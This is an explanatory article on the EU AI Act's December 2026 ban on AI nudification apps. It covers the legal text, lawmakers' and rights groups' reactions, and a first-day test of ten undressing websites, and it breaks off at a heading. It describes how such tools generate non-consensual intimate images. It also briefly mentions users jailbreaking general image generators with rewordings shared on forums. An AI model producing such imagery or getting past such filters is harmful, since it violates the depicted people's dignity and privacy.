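# Reactions to the EU ban on AI nudification apps and the gaps critics see in it

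## What the EU banned on 2 December 2026 and why

A nudification app, or nudifier, is an app, website or chatbot that uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual image. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to offer such tools in the European Union. The ban is in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), whose Article 5 lists the practices that the EU prohibits outright. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two entries to that list: AI systems that make realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, meaning sexual images of children as defined in EU law, including AI-generated ones.

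The common name "nudifier ban" is a little misleading. The ban also covers general image generators that were not built to undress people, if their makers leave out reasonable protections. It does not cover every humiliating fake, and it probably does not cover private individuals who make them at home.

### What the apps do, and to whom

The user uploads a single photo, often one copied from a social media profile. Using a technique called inpainting, an image model replaces the clothed parts of the picture with generated skin and anatomy that match the person's pose and the lighting. The body is a guess, but the model leaves the face unchanged, so people who know the person can mistake the result for a real photograph.

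Lawyers and campaigners call the images these apps produce non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning nude or sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Before these apps existed, someone who wanted to humiliate a person in this way needed a leaked or stolen nude photo or some skill with editing software. A nudifier user needs neither, so even people who have never taken an intimate picture can be targeted. Greens/EFA, the Green group in the European Parliament, lists politicians, students and colleagues among the targets on its campaign page *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*. The targets are overwhelmingly women, and *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern among members of the European Parliament.

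The official reasons for the ban are in the recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Recital 11 classes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, "in particular" against women, and names the victim's dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life as the interests at stake. It also cites the large-scale abuse that these AI systems make possible. For material showing children, it adds the danger that a supply of synthetic images makes sexual violence against them seem normal.

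Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued in the Commission's press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, that removing images after they have done harm is far from enough, and that labelling them as artificial is not enough either. She said the AI Act therefore targets the tools. Two months earlier, Shultz and colleagues, who are critics of the EU's record, had also complained that the existing rules act only after the event and depend on victims finding the images and reporting them.

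In Recital 14, the lawmakers acknowledge that the new prohibitions interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They defend the prohibitions as proportionate, mainly because they are narrow. The prohibitions cover only realistic depictions of identifiable people, made without their consent, by systems that increase the nudity or explicitness. Companies whose products serve other purposes need only have "reasonable and adequate" protections. Several limits in the articles look odd at first but make more sense as ways to keep the ban proportionate.

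### Providers, deployers, systems and models

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and the two relevant roles here are provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer is a person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is for a "personal non-professional activity". The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, reprints both definitions from Article 3, points (3) and (4).

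Both definitions are unclear in places. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the definitions, identifies two points that need careful reading. The first is how much control a firm must have over outsourced development before it counts as having "had the system developed". The second is the exclusion of personal use. Both points matter for nudifiers because a site may be little more than a payment page for somebody else's technology, and most of its customers are not using it for work.

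The act also distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained component that turns a prompt or a photo into a picture. A system is the product built around it, with an interface and perhaps filters or user accounts. The new points of Article 5 refer only to systems. A company that runs an undressing website clearly offers a system. It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who publishes only a model for others to download, although recital 12 mentions open-source releases when it discusses what a provider can reasonably do.

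### The content the ban covers

Article 5(1)(ba) covers intimate images, videos, audio "or similar material", so a fake sexual recording in someone's voice counts as well as a fake photo. The material must be realistic. It must show the intimate parts of an identifiable natural person, meaning a real human being whom others could recognise, or show that person engaged in sexually explicit activity.

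Recital 12 defines intimate parts as the genitals, anus and pubic area, as well as exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts or nipples. It defines realism as a credible, lifelike rendering of the face, voice or body. A picture can be realistic even if the setting is absurd or the body differs from the person's own, so it is no excuse that the picture shows their face on someone else's body. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or nude pictures of people who do not exist.

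The ban also does not cover partial nudity, as long as the image reveals no intimate parts and shows no sexual activity. A tool that depicts a colleague in a bikini without their consent therefore does not breach the ban on that ground alone, though the colleague may feel just as degraded. The drafters seem to have based the limit on anatomy because it is easier to define than degradation, and because they wanted to allow uses such as virtual clothes-fitting apps, which recital 12 gives as an example.

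The consent that makes such material lawful must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The first four words echo the definition in the EU's general data protection law. More importantly, the consent must be "for that generation or manipulation". A woman who posts a beach photo has therefore not agreed to an edit of it, and someone who agreed to one intimate edit has not agreed to the next. Recital 12 allows one exception, for doctors who need such images to diagnose or treat a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

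Article 5(1b) then narrows the word "manipulates". A system does not count as manipulating an existing intimate picture if it alters the picture without exposing more of the body or changing the nature of the sexual activity shown. Recital 12 gives changing the background, adding a heading and raising the contrast as examples. Someone who sharpens a stolen nude therefore does not breach this part of the AI Act, though they may break other laws. The new points concern making images and do not cover hosting or passing on finished ones.

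A separate, stricter clause, Article 5(1)(bb), covers child sexual abuse material. It refers to Directive 2011/93/EU, the EU's criminal-law directive on the sexual abuse of children, in which Article 2(c) defines the material and Article 2(e) covers live performances. The clause has no consent exception, and the exception for harmless edits in Article 5(1b) does not apply to it. It does not itself require that the child be identifiable, and recital 11 expressly counts wholly synthetic material as a grave threat to children.

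One exception remains, for cases where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had lawful authority to act. Recital 13 names two such cases. Authorities may generate or alter such material to investigate crime or conduct criminal proceedings. Testers may also check whether a system produces the material (red-teaming) when they are assessing its compliance with the ban. Without the second case, a company could hardly test its own product lawfully. The regulation does not itself create the defence, however, so testers still depend on national law.

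### How a provider or a deployer breaks the ban

Article 5(1a) limits points (ba) and (bb) by setting out when offering a system is illegal and when using one is. The conditions are the same for intimate material and for child sexual abuse material. Without them, the two points would cover almost any capable image generator, since nearly all of them could in principle produce a nude.

Article 5(1a)(a)(i) bars providers from placing a system on the EU market, or putting it into service, if its intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. Under the AI Act, intended purpose depends on what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a site's promise to "undress anyone" is evidence that its system is covered by the ban. Having good filters is not a defence under this clause.

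The only way for such a business to stay legal is to offer a system meant for making intimate images of people who have agreed, because the prohibited material is by definition made without consent. Recital 12 adds that the provider should distribute the system in a way that allows the "reliable collection and demonstration" of the depicted person's consent. A box that the uploader ticks would hardly meet this condition, because the uploader is usually not the person in the picture.

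**Offering a system that fails the safeguards test.** A provider offering a system built for another purpose breaches Article 5(1a)(a)(ii) only if the system meets two conditions. First, its design, training, capabilities or user features must make the prohibited material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A one-off result is not enough, and the provider is probably not responsible if a user has to rebuild the software to produce a nude. Second, the system must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome and correct misuse once somebody has observed or reported it.

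A company whose filter was decent at launch can still breach the ban later if users publish a way around it and the company does nothing to correct the problem. Recital 12 suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and finished pictures, detecting abusive accounts and acting on complaints. It calls measures adequate when they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. That standard is softer than the article's own word, "reliably". How much of this material a system can still produce without breaking the law is the question behind the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The recital adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or edit images.

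Under Article 5(1a)(b), use is illegal only if the deployer uses the system in order to make the prohibited material, whether or not the system itself is legal. Recital 12 includes deployers who bypass a lawful product's filters and those who exploit a product that never had any. It excludes accidental generation and the use of a poorly protected generator for harmless work. For example, an advertising agency does not break this rule just because its image software would have made a nude if asked.

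The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (June 2026) merges the two rules for providers into one sentence, which bars them from marketing "these systems" unless they come with adequate safeguards. That is right for a general image generator but too lenient for a purpose-built nudifier, which is illegal whatever filters it has, as long as its purpose stays the same. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, treats providers and deployers separately, which is the safer way to read Article 5(1a).

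### The rules applied to one photo

Suppose a woman has a holiday photo on a public profile, fully dressed, and a man she knows saves it.

He first finds a website that undresses people in photos for a few euros a picture. Its operator offers the service under its own brand, so it appears to be a provider even if the image model came from elsewhere. In that case, whether the operator "has developed" the system may be disputed. The picture would be realistic and show the woman's intimate parts, she is identifiable, and she has not consented. The site's purpose is to undress people. The operator breaches Article 5(1)(ba) together with 5(1a)(a)(i) by offering the service in the EU, even before the man uploads anything.

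Now suppose he asks a general image generator, one that people use for posters and birthday cards, to undress her. It refuses, even after he rewords the request five times. Here the provider seems safe, since its safeguards worked against foreseeable misuse. Suppose instead that a rewording shared openly on forums produces a nude on most attempts, and the company has known this for weeks. The outcome is then foreseeable and reproducible without technical modification, and nobody has corrected the reported misuse. The company is probably in breach, although it never wanted such pictures and forbids them in its terms.

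Article 5(1)(ba) lists "the use" of a system among the banned acts, but Article 5(1a)(b) restricts this to use by a deployer, and someone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity is not a deployer. On the plain wording, the man making the images at home therefore does not breach the AI Act with either tool. He would if he did it as part of his work, for example for a gossip site that pays him. The definition does not settle whether making sexual images of an acquaintance counts as a "personal" activity once he starts sending them to others.

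Recitals 15 and 16 leave room for other laws, which have their own conditions. The same conduct may be a crime under those laws, and the victim keeps whatever remedies national law gives her over her image and privacy. The ban itself is product regulation. It deals mainly with whoever supplies the tool and won't punish the man in the example.

On the day the ban began to apply, the European Commission published draft guidelines on it and invited comments until 8 January 2027. The new guidelines will accompany its older ones on the rest of Article 5. The Commission describes those older guidelines as non-binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on interpretation.

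### From proposal to law

The Commission originally proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as a simplification package to ease and postpone parts of the AI Act for companies. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026, and its negotiators reached a deal on 7 May with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who steered the file for Parliament's civil liberties committee, credited Parliament with fighting for the ban and called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". That is a fair description for purpose-built nudifiers, but whether the ban applies to other AI systems depends on their safeguards.

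The European Parliament reports that it gave its final approval on 16 June, with 423 votes for, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The vote is a poor measure of support for the ban, because members voted on the whole package, including the delay of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette, on 24 July, and entered into force on 27 July.

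Nudifiers became illegal under the AI Act on 2 December 2026, the date the amended Article 113 set for points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5 and their accompanying paragraphs to apply. The older prohibitions in Article 5 had applied since 2 February 2025. Companies had a little over four months from the amendments' entry into force, and nearly seven from the deal, to change their products or withdraw them.

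The ban also covers systems already on the market before 2 December 2026, which Parliament described as the deadline for companies to bring their systems in line. The AI Act exempts many older high-risk systems until their makers change the design significantly. However, the amended Article 111(2), which contains that exemption, states that it does not affect the application of Article 5, which contains the ban.

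### The fines

Breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the AI Act. *Chapter XII*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the act's penalty rules, reprints Article 99(3), which allows fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €700 million. National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's department for the act, share enforcement of the ban.

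Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures, not the higher. Slightly larger companies, which EU law calls small mid-caps, get that relief for lesser breaches of the act but not for this one. A small nudifier business with yearly sales of €3 million therefore faces a fine of at most €210,000, not €35 million. The larger figure is a threat to a large technology company whose image generator has weak filters. For a small site whose only business is nudification, the order to stop is likely to hurt more than the fine, provided that the order can be enforced.

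## The first reactions from lawmakers, the press and rights groups

Lawmakers welcomed the ban as a win for women and children when it took effect on 2 December 2026. Newspapers were more doubtful about how much it would change. In June, nine digital rights and human rights organisations had already condemned the whole law containing the ban and asked the European Parliament to vote it down, although they consider the abuse real and severe.

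### Lawmakers welcome the ban, and claim it

Speaking for the Commission, Virkkunen called fake nudes made without consent a form of gender-based violence and warned that the Commission "will not hesitate" to hold providers to account. The same day, the Commission sent questions to Apple, Google and Meta about nudification apps on their services. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026), a Euronews report, opens with the two events together. The Commission sent the questions under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content and related risks, so sending them does not enforce the ban.

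Members of the European Parliament added the ban to their negotiating position in March 2026. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had contained nothing on nudifiers. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises the members' position and the delays they wanted for other duties.

McNamara and the Swedish member Arba Kokalari were the co-rapporteurs, or lead members, for the file. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reprints a statement from the eve of the ban in which McNamara said that for too long victims had to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and that "now we are stopping it at source". Kitson also reports that up to 95% of deepfakes online are non-consensual pornographic images and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women.

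McNamara said in Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* that someone can take a picture from a family gathering, or one sent to a friend, and turn it into something violating. The victim then faces humiliation and threats, and knows that the image may stay online for good. Virkkunen also argues for targeting the tools because nobody can reliably recall an image once others have copied it. This is a good reason to regulate nudifiers, but it doesn't show whether regulators can reach the people who run them.

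Some of these statements make the ban sound broader than it is. McNamara said that those who deliberately use AI to make such images "must be prohibited from doing so", and asked the public to imagine a young woman who finds that someone has put her photo into an AI application. An acquaintance who did this in a private capacity would not be a deployer, so the ban probably would not apply. Irish Legal News also reported that "platforms" in breach face the large fines, but a social network does not fall under the ban merely because it hosts the finished picture.

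Several politicians have claimed credit. McNamara said, "I made sure this issue was brought into the AI Act Omnibus". In a March 2026 press release, *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU*, the Greens/EFA group traced the ban to its own amendment. Kim van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the group in the internal market committee, called the ban a "huge win" and said they had to push hard against Conservatives to get it. In the Council, the Belgian digital minister Vanessa Matz backed what The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) calls the "Grok amendment", after the chatbot whose users had made thousands of nude images of people, including minors. These claims are compatible, since a political group can draft an amendment that a rapporteur negotiates and ministers support.

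On 20 May, Euronews (2026) gave another origin for the ban, reporting that lawmakers championed it partly in response to fake intimate images of Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, which circulated in early May. The images cannot have prompted the ban, because Parliament had already included it in the position it adopted on 26 March. They may have strengthened support in the last days before negotiators closed the deal on 7 May.

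Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator in the civil liberties committee, gave a different reason for the ban than McNamara did. She said that providers had so far avoided responsibility, and that any company whose system can generate realistic images or videos must take "all necessary measures" against misuse. The adopted text requires only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

In the last week of November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, The Brussels Times reported.

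### The press sees a partial victory

The Irish Times' *EU ban on nudification apps is a victory of sorts* (2026), published the day after the ban took effect, adds in its headline that the war is "far from over". Its summary line says that AI in general has brought some benefits but has also "chipped away at trust". A ban on one kind of tool is unlikely to repair that trust. People who can no longer tell whether a photo is genuine have the same difficulty with a forged invoice or a cloned voice on the phone, and the new points of Article 5 cover neither unless the content is intimate or shows child sexual abuse.

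In Euronews' *A first step or a cure-all?* (2026), Lauren Walker, writing for the fact-checking desk, asked more directly whether the ban would stop all illegal material from getting through. The desk's other language editions lean towards the more modest answer. The headline of the Russian version, *ЕС запретил ИИ‑сервисы сексуализированных дипфейков, эксперты называют меру первым шагом* (2026), reports that experts call the measure a first step. The headline of the Spanish version, *La UE prohíbe las herramientas de 'nudificación' mientras se cuestiona su eficacia* (2026), reports that people are questioning the ban's effectiveness.

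The legislators never adopted "cure-all" as their standard. In recital 12, they accept safeguards for general image generators that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material, so they expected some of it to get through. Walker's summary also describes the banned products as platforms "intended" to create intimate images without consent. That description fits purpose-built nudifiers but leaves out the safeguards test for general-purpose tools. The test may matter more in the long run because far more people use those tools.

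It is fair to call the ban a "first step" if further action follows. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest purpose-built sites were still online on the first day, so there was little sign of an immediate effect on them. The largest operators had therefore not all withdrawn voluntarily in the months between the deal and the deadline. The count was made on the first morning, when regulators had barely had time to open a case, so it cannot show that the ban has failed.

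### The objection that the ban came too late

Mary McGill, who researches online abuse of women at the University of Galway, welcomed the ban in May, soon after negotiators agreed on it. But she argues in *Laws on AI sexual abuse images are too late for many victims* that regulators once again acted only after predictable harm. Researchers had already warned that nudification apps overwhelmingly target women and girls with little regard for consent, and people were already using the apps to humiliate women. McGill thinks lawmakers saw the urgency only when the abuse reached the "main street" of the internet, through Grok on the social network X in late 2025.

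McGill writes that if the EU had prohibited early versions of nudification technology, a major platform would have been less likely to build the function in. The move to a major platform greatly increased the harm. McGill cites estimates that Grok could produce over 6,000 nudified images an hour, compared with fewer than one hundred for other nudification tools, and X gave its users an easy way to spread them.

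Whether an earlier ban would have prevented this depends on its wording. A rule against purpose-built undressing apps alone would not have applied to Grok, a general chatbot, but a rule like the present safeguards test might well have. It would have required xAI to consider foreseeable misuse before releasing the image feature. The anatomical limit would still have mattered, though. McGill gives "put her in bikini" as an example of what users asked for, and such pictures generally fall outside even the present ban.

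McNamara has partly answered the criticism that policymakers were slow to act. In an interview that Euronews (2026) published on 19 May, he said that they had not necessarily underestimated how AI was developing, but that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until now". According to the article, the EU had treated nudification mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law specifically prohibited it. This adequately describes the gap but doesn't explain why it lasted so long. McGill is more convincing on that point, because the warnings came before the scandal.

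The complaint persisted into October, when a photo caption in The Irish Times' *AI deepfakes* (2026) noted that the ban was coming but had taken "far too long to get to this point". An earlier ban would have helped people whose images already circulate, but this one changes little for them. Because it restricts what companies may offer from now on, McGill is right to call it cold comfort to those already hurt.

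### The rights groups' case against the package

The nine organisations set out their position in June 2026 in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, signed it with Amnesty International, Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, among others. The signatories objected most to the delay of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education, policing and border control. Many of these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

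The delay gives companies a reason to launch high-risk systems before the new deadline, because the AI Act exempts many older ones. EDRi and its partners consider this side effect perverse.

The groups also criticised a loss of public information. Some providers decide for themselves that a system used in a sensitive area is not high-risk. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring them to register such systems in a public EU database. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement, which the groups see as preventing a rollback. But providers no longer have to enter their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system, which will make it harder for outsiders to check whether companies have classified their products correctly.

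A third dispute concerned AI in industrial machinery, which the Omnibus moves from the AI Act's general rules to the separate law on machines. In March, Van Sparrentak had warned against a much wider German Christian Democratic plan that would have exempted medical devices, toys, smartwatches and smart glasses. The final deal moved only machinery. The groups still fear for workers, because machinery law deals with physical safety and was not written to address monitoring or discrimination.

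None of this directly weakens the ban on nudifiers, because the ban does not depend on the high-risk rules. The groups are making a political point when they warn against using "a headline ban" to make a deregulatory package look as if it protects rights. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a shorter account of the joint position, likewise warns that the ban should not distract from delayed safeguards, weaker transparency and new loopholes.

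EDRi and its partners argue that it is incoherent to celebrate a ban on nudifiers while weakening data protection, transparency and means of redress elsewhere, because these protections help people to prevent, detect and challenge this kind of abuse. The argument has some force, since privacy law was among the few instruments available to victims before December. But it depends largely on the Data Omnibus, a companion proposal that would reopen the EU's data protection rules and that the groups fear will narrow what counts as personal data. If that does not happen, the AI Omnibus itself seems to do little harm to victims of nudifiers.

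The organisations also accuse the EU of addressing some harms while ignoring others. The AI Act still lets police and migration authorities use systems that purportedly read people's emotions. European companies can also still develop and export AI systems that they cannot sell in the EU. On that reading, a developer in the EU could build a nudifier solely for customers abroad without breaching the new ban, even though the law classes the resulting images as sexual violence.

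### Too broad, or too narrow?

In the joint paper, EDRi and its partners also worry that the concepts of intimacy and sexual content in the ban on intimate material are too broad and could harm people it was not meant to target. Their examples include sex workers, adults who make sexual images consensually, providers of sexual health information and security researchers. They insist that a provider should not be liable merely because someone can trick its general-purpose system into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking).

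The final text addresses much of this through its consent rule and the conditions of its safeguards test. The groups call the text's distinctions between purpose-built systems, general ones and deliberate misuse "theoretically important", but they remain cautious about how these distinctions will work.

Their caution is reasonable on one point, over-filtering. A company that runs a general image generator usually cannot tell whether the woman in an uploaded photo has agreed to an intimate edit. Refusing every such request costs less than checking consent, and the possible fine of 7% of turnover is a strong reason to refuse. As a result, people who want to make lawful, consensual images will probably lose some uses of mainstream products. Most readers will see that loss as modest beside the harm to people digitally undressed without their knowledge, but it still matters, and it may affect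 sex workers more than others.

The groups also complain that the ban focuses on identifiable people and body parts, when the real issue for adults is consent. This conflicts with their objection that the law's concepts are too broad. If the law dropped the list of body parts and prohibited any degrading or sexualised edit made without consent, it would cover the bikini pictures, but it would have to rely on even looser concepts. The drafters chose a boundary that companies can apply but that misses some abuse. A better one may exist, but it would need the careful consultation that the groups say never took place.

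### Whether Parliament should have used another procedure

Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission regularly reviews the list of prohibited practices and can propose changes every year. EDRi and its partners argue that a ban on nudifiers should have gone through this review, with proper public consultation, particularly of the communities affected. Instead, lawmakers added it to a bill that the Commission had presented as technical simplification and had not supported with a robust impact assessment. The groups fear the precedent more than this particular change, because a later majority could use another fast-moving bill to remove a prohibition from the Act.

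Lawmakers have defended the package on other grounds. McNamara told the European Parliament's press service in June that the Omnibus was about "establishing legal certainty by extending certain timelines", and that it preserved the act's architecture and strengthened protections where possible. He called the machinery change limited and subject to clear safeguards. When negotiators reached their deal, the European Commission promised in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that implementation would be easier for businesses and the act's benefits for society would remain intact. Supporters quoted by Euronews called the delay pragmatic relief for companies that struggle to compete with American and Chinese rivals.

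Fixed dates give companies certainty, and McNamara can fairly point to the ban as a protection that the Omnibus strengthened. But the groups reply that timely guidance and better-funded authorities would have provided certainty without postponing anyone's rights. The need for certainty about deadlines also doesn't explain why the ban had to be in the same package as the delays. Members of Parliament who wanted one and opposed the other had to accept or reject both in the final vote. The Greens' discomfort shows in their press release, where they celebrate the ban but describe the Commission's proposal as deregulation under the pretext of cutting red tape.

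A better defence of the "rushed" Omnibus procedure is that it probably protected people from these apps sooner than a separate proposal would have. The Omnibus was already before Parliament when the Grok scandal broke. Parliament adopted its position in March 2026, and the ban applied a little over eight months later. Under Article 112, the Commission would first have had to write a separate proposal, which would then still have needed the approval of Parliament and the Council.

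McGill thinks the EU acted too slowly, while the rights groups think it rushed. Both can be right, because the Commission could have used the annual review in 2025, before the scandal, and consulted properly while there was time. By early 2026 lawmakers had worse options, and adding the ban to the Omnibus was defensible, but it meant the ban received less scrutiny. The Commission began consulting the public on how to interpret the ban only on the day it took effect, and its guidelines can clarify the wording of Article 5 but cannot change it.

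## A first-day test of ten nudification websites

On the morning the ban took effect, two researchers found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The researchers were Mantzarlis, who writes for Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and Benjamin Shultz, lead author of *Targeted and Ignored*. They also uploaded a picture to all ten sites to test for safeguards, and no safeguard stopped it.

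Many of the sites can also turn a photo into an explicit video, with a menu of sex acts and poses to choose from.

### What the sites did with the picture

The researchers used a photorealistic, AI-generated image of a woman to avoid using a real person's photo without consent. No site rejected the image because of its content. Eight started undressing the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The Austrian Greens put the number of sites showing free nudes at five in a press release (Grüne, 2026) that draws on a version of the analysis from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation.

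The four sites that showed no free nude were not necessarily more careful. Two required payment first, which protects nobody, and the other two removed only some of the woman's clothing for free. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), a summary of WIRED magazine's report on the audit, says that eight sites removed items of clothing and six undressed the woman fully.

An older test suggests that some sites stop short of explicit pictures because they charge for them. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch foundation that works on online sexual abuse, examined ten nudification websites in November 2025 and found that two offered lingerie and bikini edits for free but kept more explicit pictures for paying customers. The free edits alone would probably fall outside the AI Act's list of intimate parts, but that doesn't make such a site lawful, because the ban also applies to what the operator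 sells.

These businesses attract customers with free pictures. Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a German explainer on the ban, that the first few cost nothing and that an email address is enough to sign up. Beyond the free pictures, the sites in the Dutch test sold credits or subscriptions, mostly for £5 to £60, though one had plans of up to £400. Several also paid users a share of what their invited friends spent, in one case half.

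All ten sites received the picture, but only nine were accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December, so the researchers must have tested at least one site earlier or from somewhere else. The results are therefore good evidence of how the sites behaved around the start of the ban, but slightly weaker evidence that all of them continued unchanged after it.

### The consent checkbox

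The sites appear to have responded to the law mainly by asking users, through checkboxes and pop-up warnings, to confirm that they have the consent of the person in the photo. According to Grüne, nine of the ten sites mention consent only in their terms of use, mostly as a simple checkbox.

This falls well short of the AI Act's requirement that the depicted person explicitly agree to the particular edit. The site never contacts that person. Where the tick is part of the terms of use, users may give it when they sign up, before they have chosen a photo, so it can hardly be specific to one picture.

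The box may still help an operator whose terms forbid non-consensual pictures argue that the site's intended purpose is lawful and that customers who lie are to blame. The argument is weak because these sites advertise that they undress people in uploaded photos. Even if a regulator accepted it, the site would still have to pass the safeguards test, and a box that anyone can tick does not reliably prevent misuse.

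Operators can build filters when they want to. In the Dutch test, two sites blocked an upload because the person looked too young, but most of the sites Offlimits tried did not block uploads of minors. Another site, a general photo-editing service owned by a company in China, returned an error when the tester typed "nude" but still produced lingerie and bikini pictures.

Consent is harder to check than age or a forbidden word, because a photo doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to the edit. A serious check would have to involve that person, for example through a live video that the site compares with the photo. Few customers who want to undress a classmate or colleague would pass such a check, so a site that required one would probably lose much of its business.

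### What a picture of nobody can prove

The ban on intimate material protects identifiable people, and the woman in the test picture does not exist, so the nudes that the sites made of her were not prohibited material in themselves. An operator could argue that its system would have stopped a photo of a real woman. It might claim that the system recognises AI-generated pictures and allows them as harmless, or that it blocks pictures matching a list of well-known faces.

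An outside tester can't rule this out. In their own article, Mantzarlis and Shultz write only that it is unclear whether the sites can prevent non-consensual images. Others made stronger claims. Grüne state that none of the sites has effective protections, and WIRED reported that the researchers found "no meaningful guardrails".

The bolder wording is probably right about consent. The picture was photorealistic, so a site that required proof of consent for realistic photos would have required it here. The test tells us less about narrower protections, such as a block on politicians' faces, because a picture of an invented woman wouldn't trigger them.

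A regulator may not need to upload a test image to act against a site whose advertising makes its purpose clear. Upload tests become important when the operator claims to serve only consenting adults, or when the product is a general image editor and the case depends on its safeguards.

### Why better tests are difficult to run lawfully

The most direct test would use a photo of a real person who has not consented, but this would do to that person what the ban is meant to prevent, and it could be a crime. The minister David van Weel told the Dutch parliament, in answers that Offlimits reprints, that Dutch criminal law covers producing sexual images without the depicted person's consent.

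Researchers could instead upload photos of themselves or of volunteers. The resulting nudes would also be lawful because the people shown, though identifiable, would have consented. This would be a much better test than using an invented face. Consent can't be detected from a photo, so if a site undresses a volunteer without requiring proof of it, the site presumably does the same to everyone else.

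Volunteers would take a risk, however, by sending their photo to a business that will make a sexual image of them and may keep it. Offlimits found that the sites stored the nude images on their own servers and that most gave no information about who ran them, so a volunteer who later wanted her pictures deleted might have no one to contact.

Tests with pictures of children raise almost the opposite legal difficulty. The AI Act's clause on child sexual abuse material does not itself require an identifiable child, so a test with an invented child could produce direct evidence of a breach. But the resulting image could be illegal for private researchers to make or possess, unless national law provides a defence.

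Mantzarlis and Shultz propose giving regulators full visibility into how nudifiers process uploaded images, so that inspectors could see which model receives a photo, whether any filter examines it first and what would make the system reject it. Their other proposal is a safe harbour, which would legally protect testers who follow agreed rules and use real photos that people have donated for the purpose.

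The first proposal would give a clearer answer, but it works only if a regulator can find the operator and compel it to cooperate. A test with donated photos needs no cooperation, so it is more practical for businesses that are anonymous or abroad. It would need firm rules about who may run the tests and what happens to the photos afterwards. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether donors may withdraw, since nobody can guarantee that a site will delete a photo it has received.

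### Whether the ban is only "a recommendation"

In a remark quoted by Bot Mutiny, Shultz told WIRED that for now the ban works as "a recommendation, rather than a prohibition". He added that anyone who checks one box is free to commit "all the crimes you would like". This fairly describes what a visitor to these sites found that day, but it is too early to judge the ban itself that way.

Critics still have some reason to judge the ban by its first day. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, said the Commission had promised to enforce it from day one. She compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras. Her Dutch colleague Kim van Sparrentak said she was "devastated" to see the tools still online.

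NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine sites were still up that afternoon and that Green members had commissioned the research. The Austrian Greens' release credits the analysis to Agora Digitale Transformation and Indicator and does not mention the Greens commissioning it. The Greens had fought for the ban and wanted it enforced at once, so it would be useful to know whether they were involved, but anyone could have checked the main finding by visiting the sites.

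The only one of the ten sites that appeared to have gone offline was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU. WIRED reported that two of the ten were registered in the EU or connected to it, and that the other eight operated from outside. If the Estonian site was one of those two, then one of the two operators that European authorities could easily reach withdrew, and none of the other eight did. Nothing shows that the ban caused the closure, and two sites are far too few for a pattern. Still, this is what one would expect if operators respond more to the chance of punishment, which depends on national regulators, than to the wording of the law.

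The history of these businesses supports Shultz's pessimism better than a test on a single morning does. A year before the ban, Offlimits argued that such sites broke EU data protection law by processing sexual images without the depicted person's consent, and the Digital Services Act by not disclosing who ran them. Van Weel saw no reason at the time to tighten Dutch law. If Offlimits was right, these sites were already ignoring several laws, and another will change little unless someone enforces it.

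### How many people use the sites

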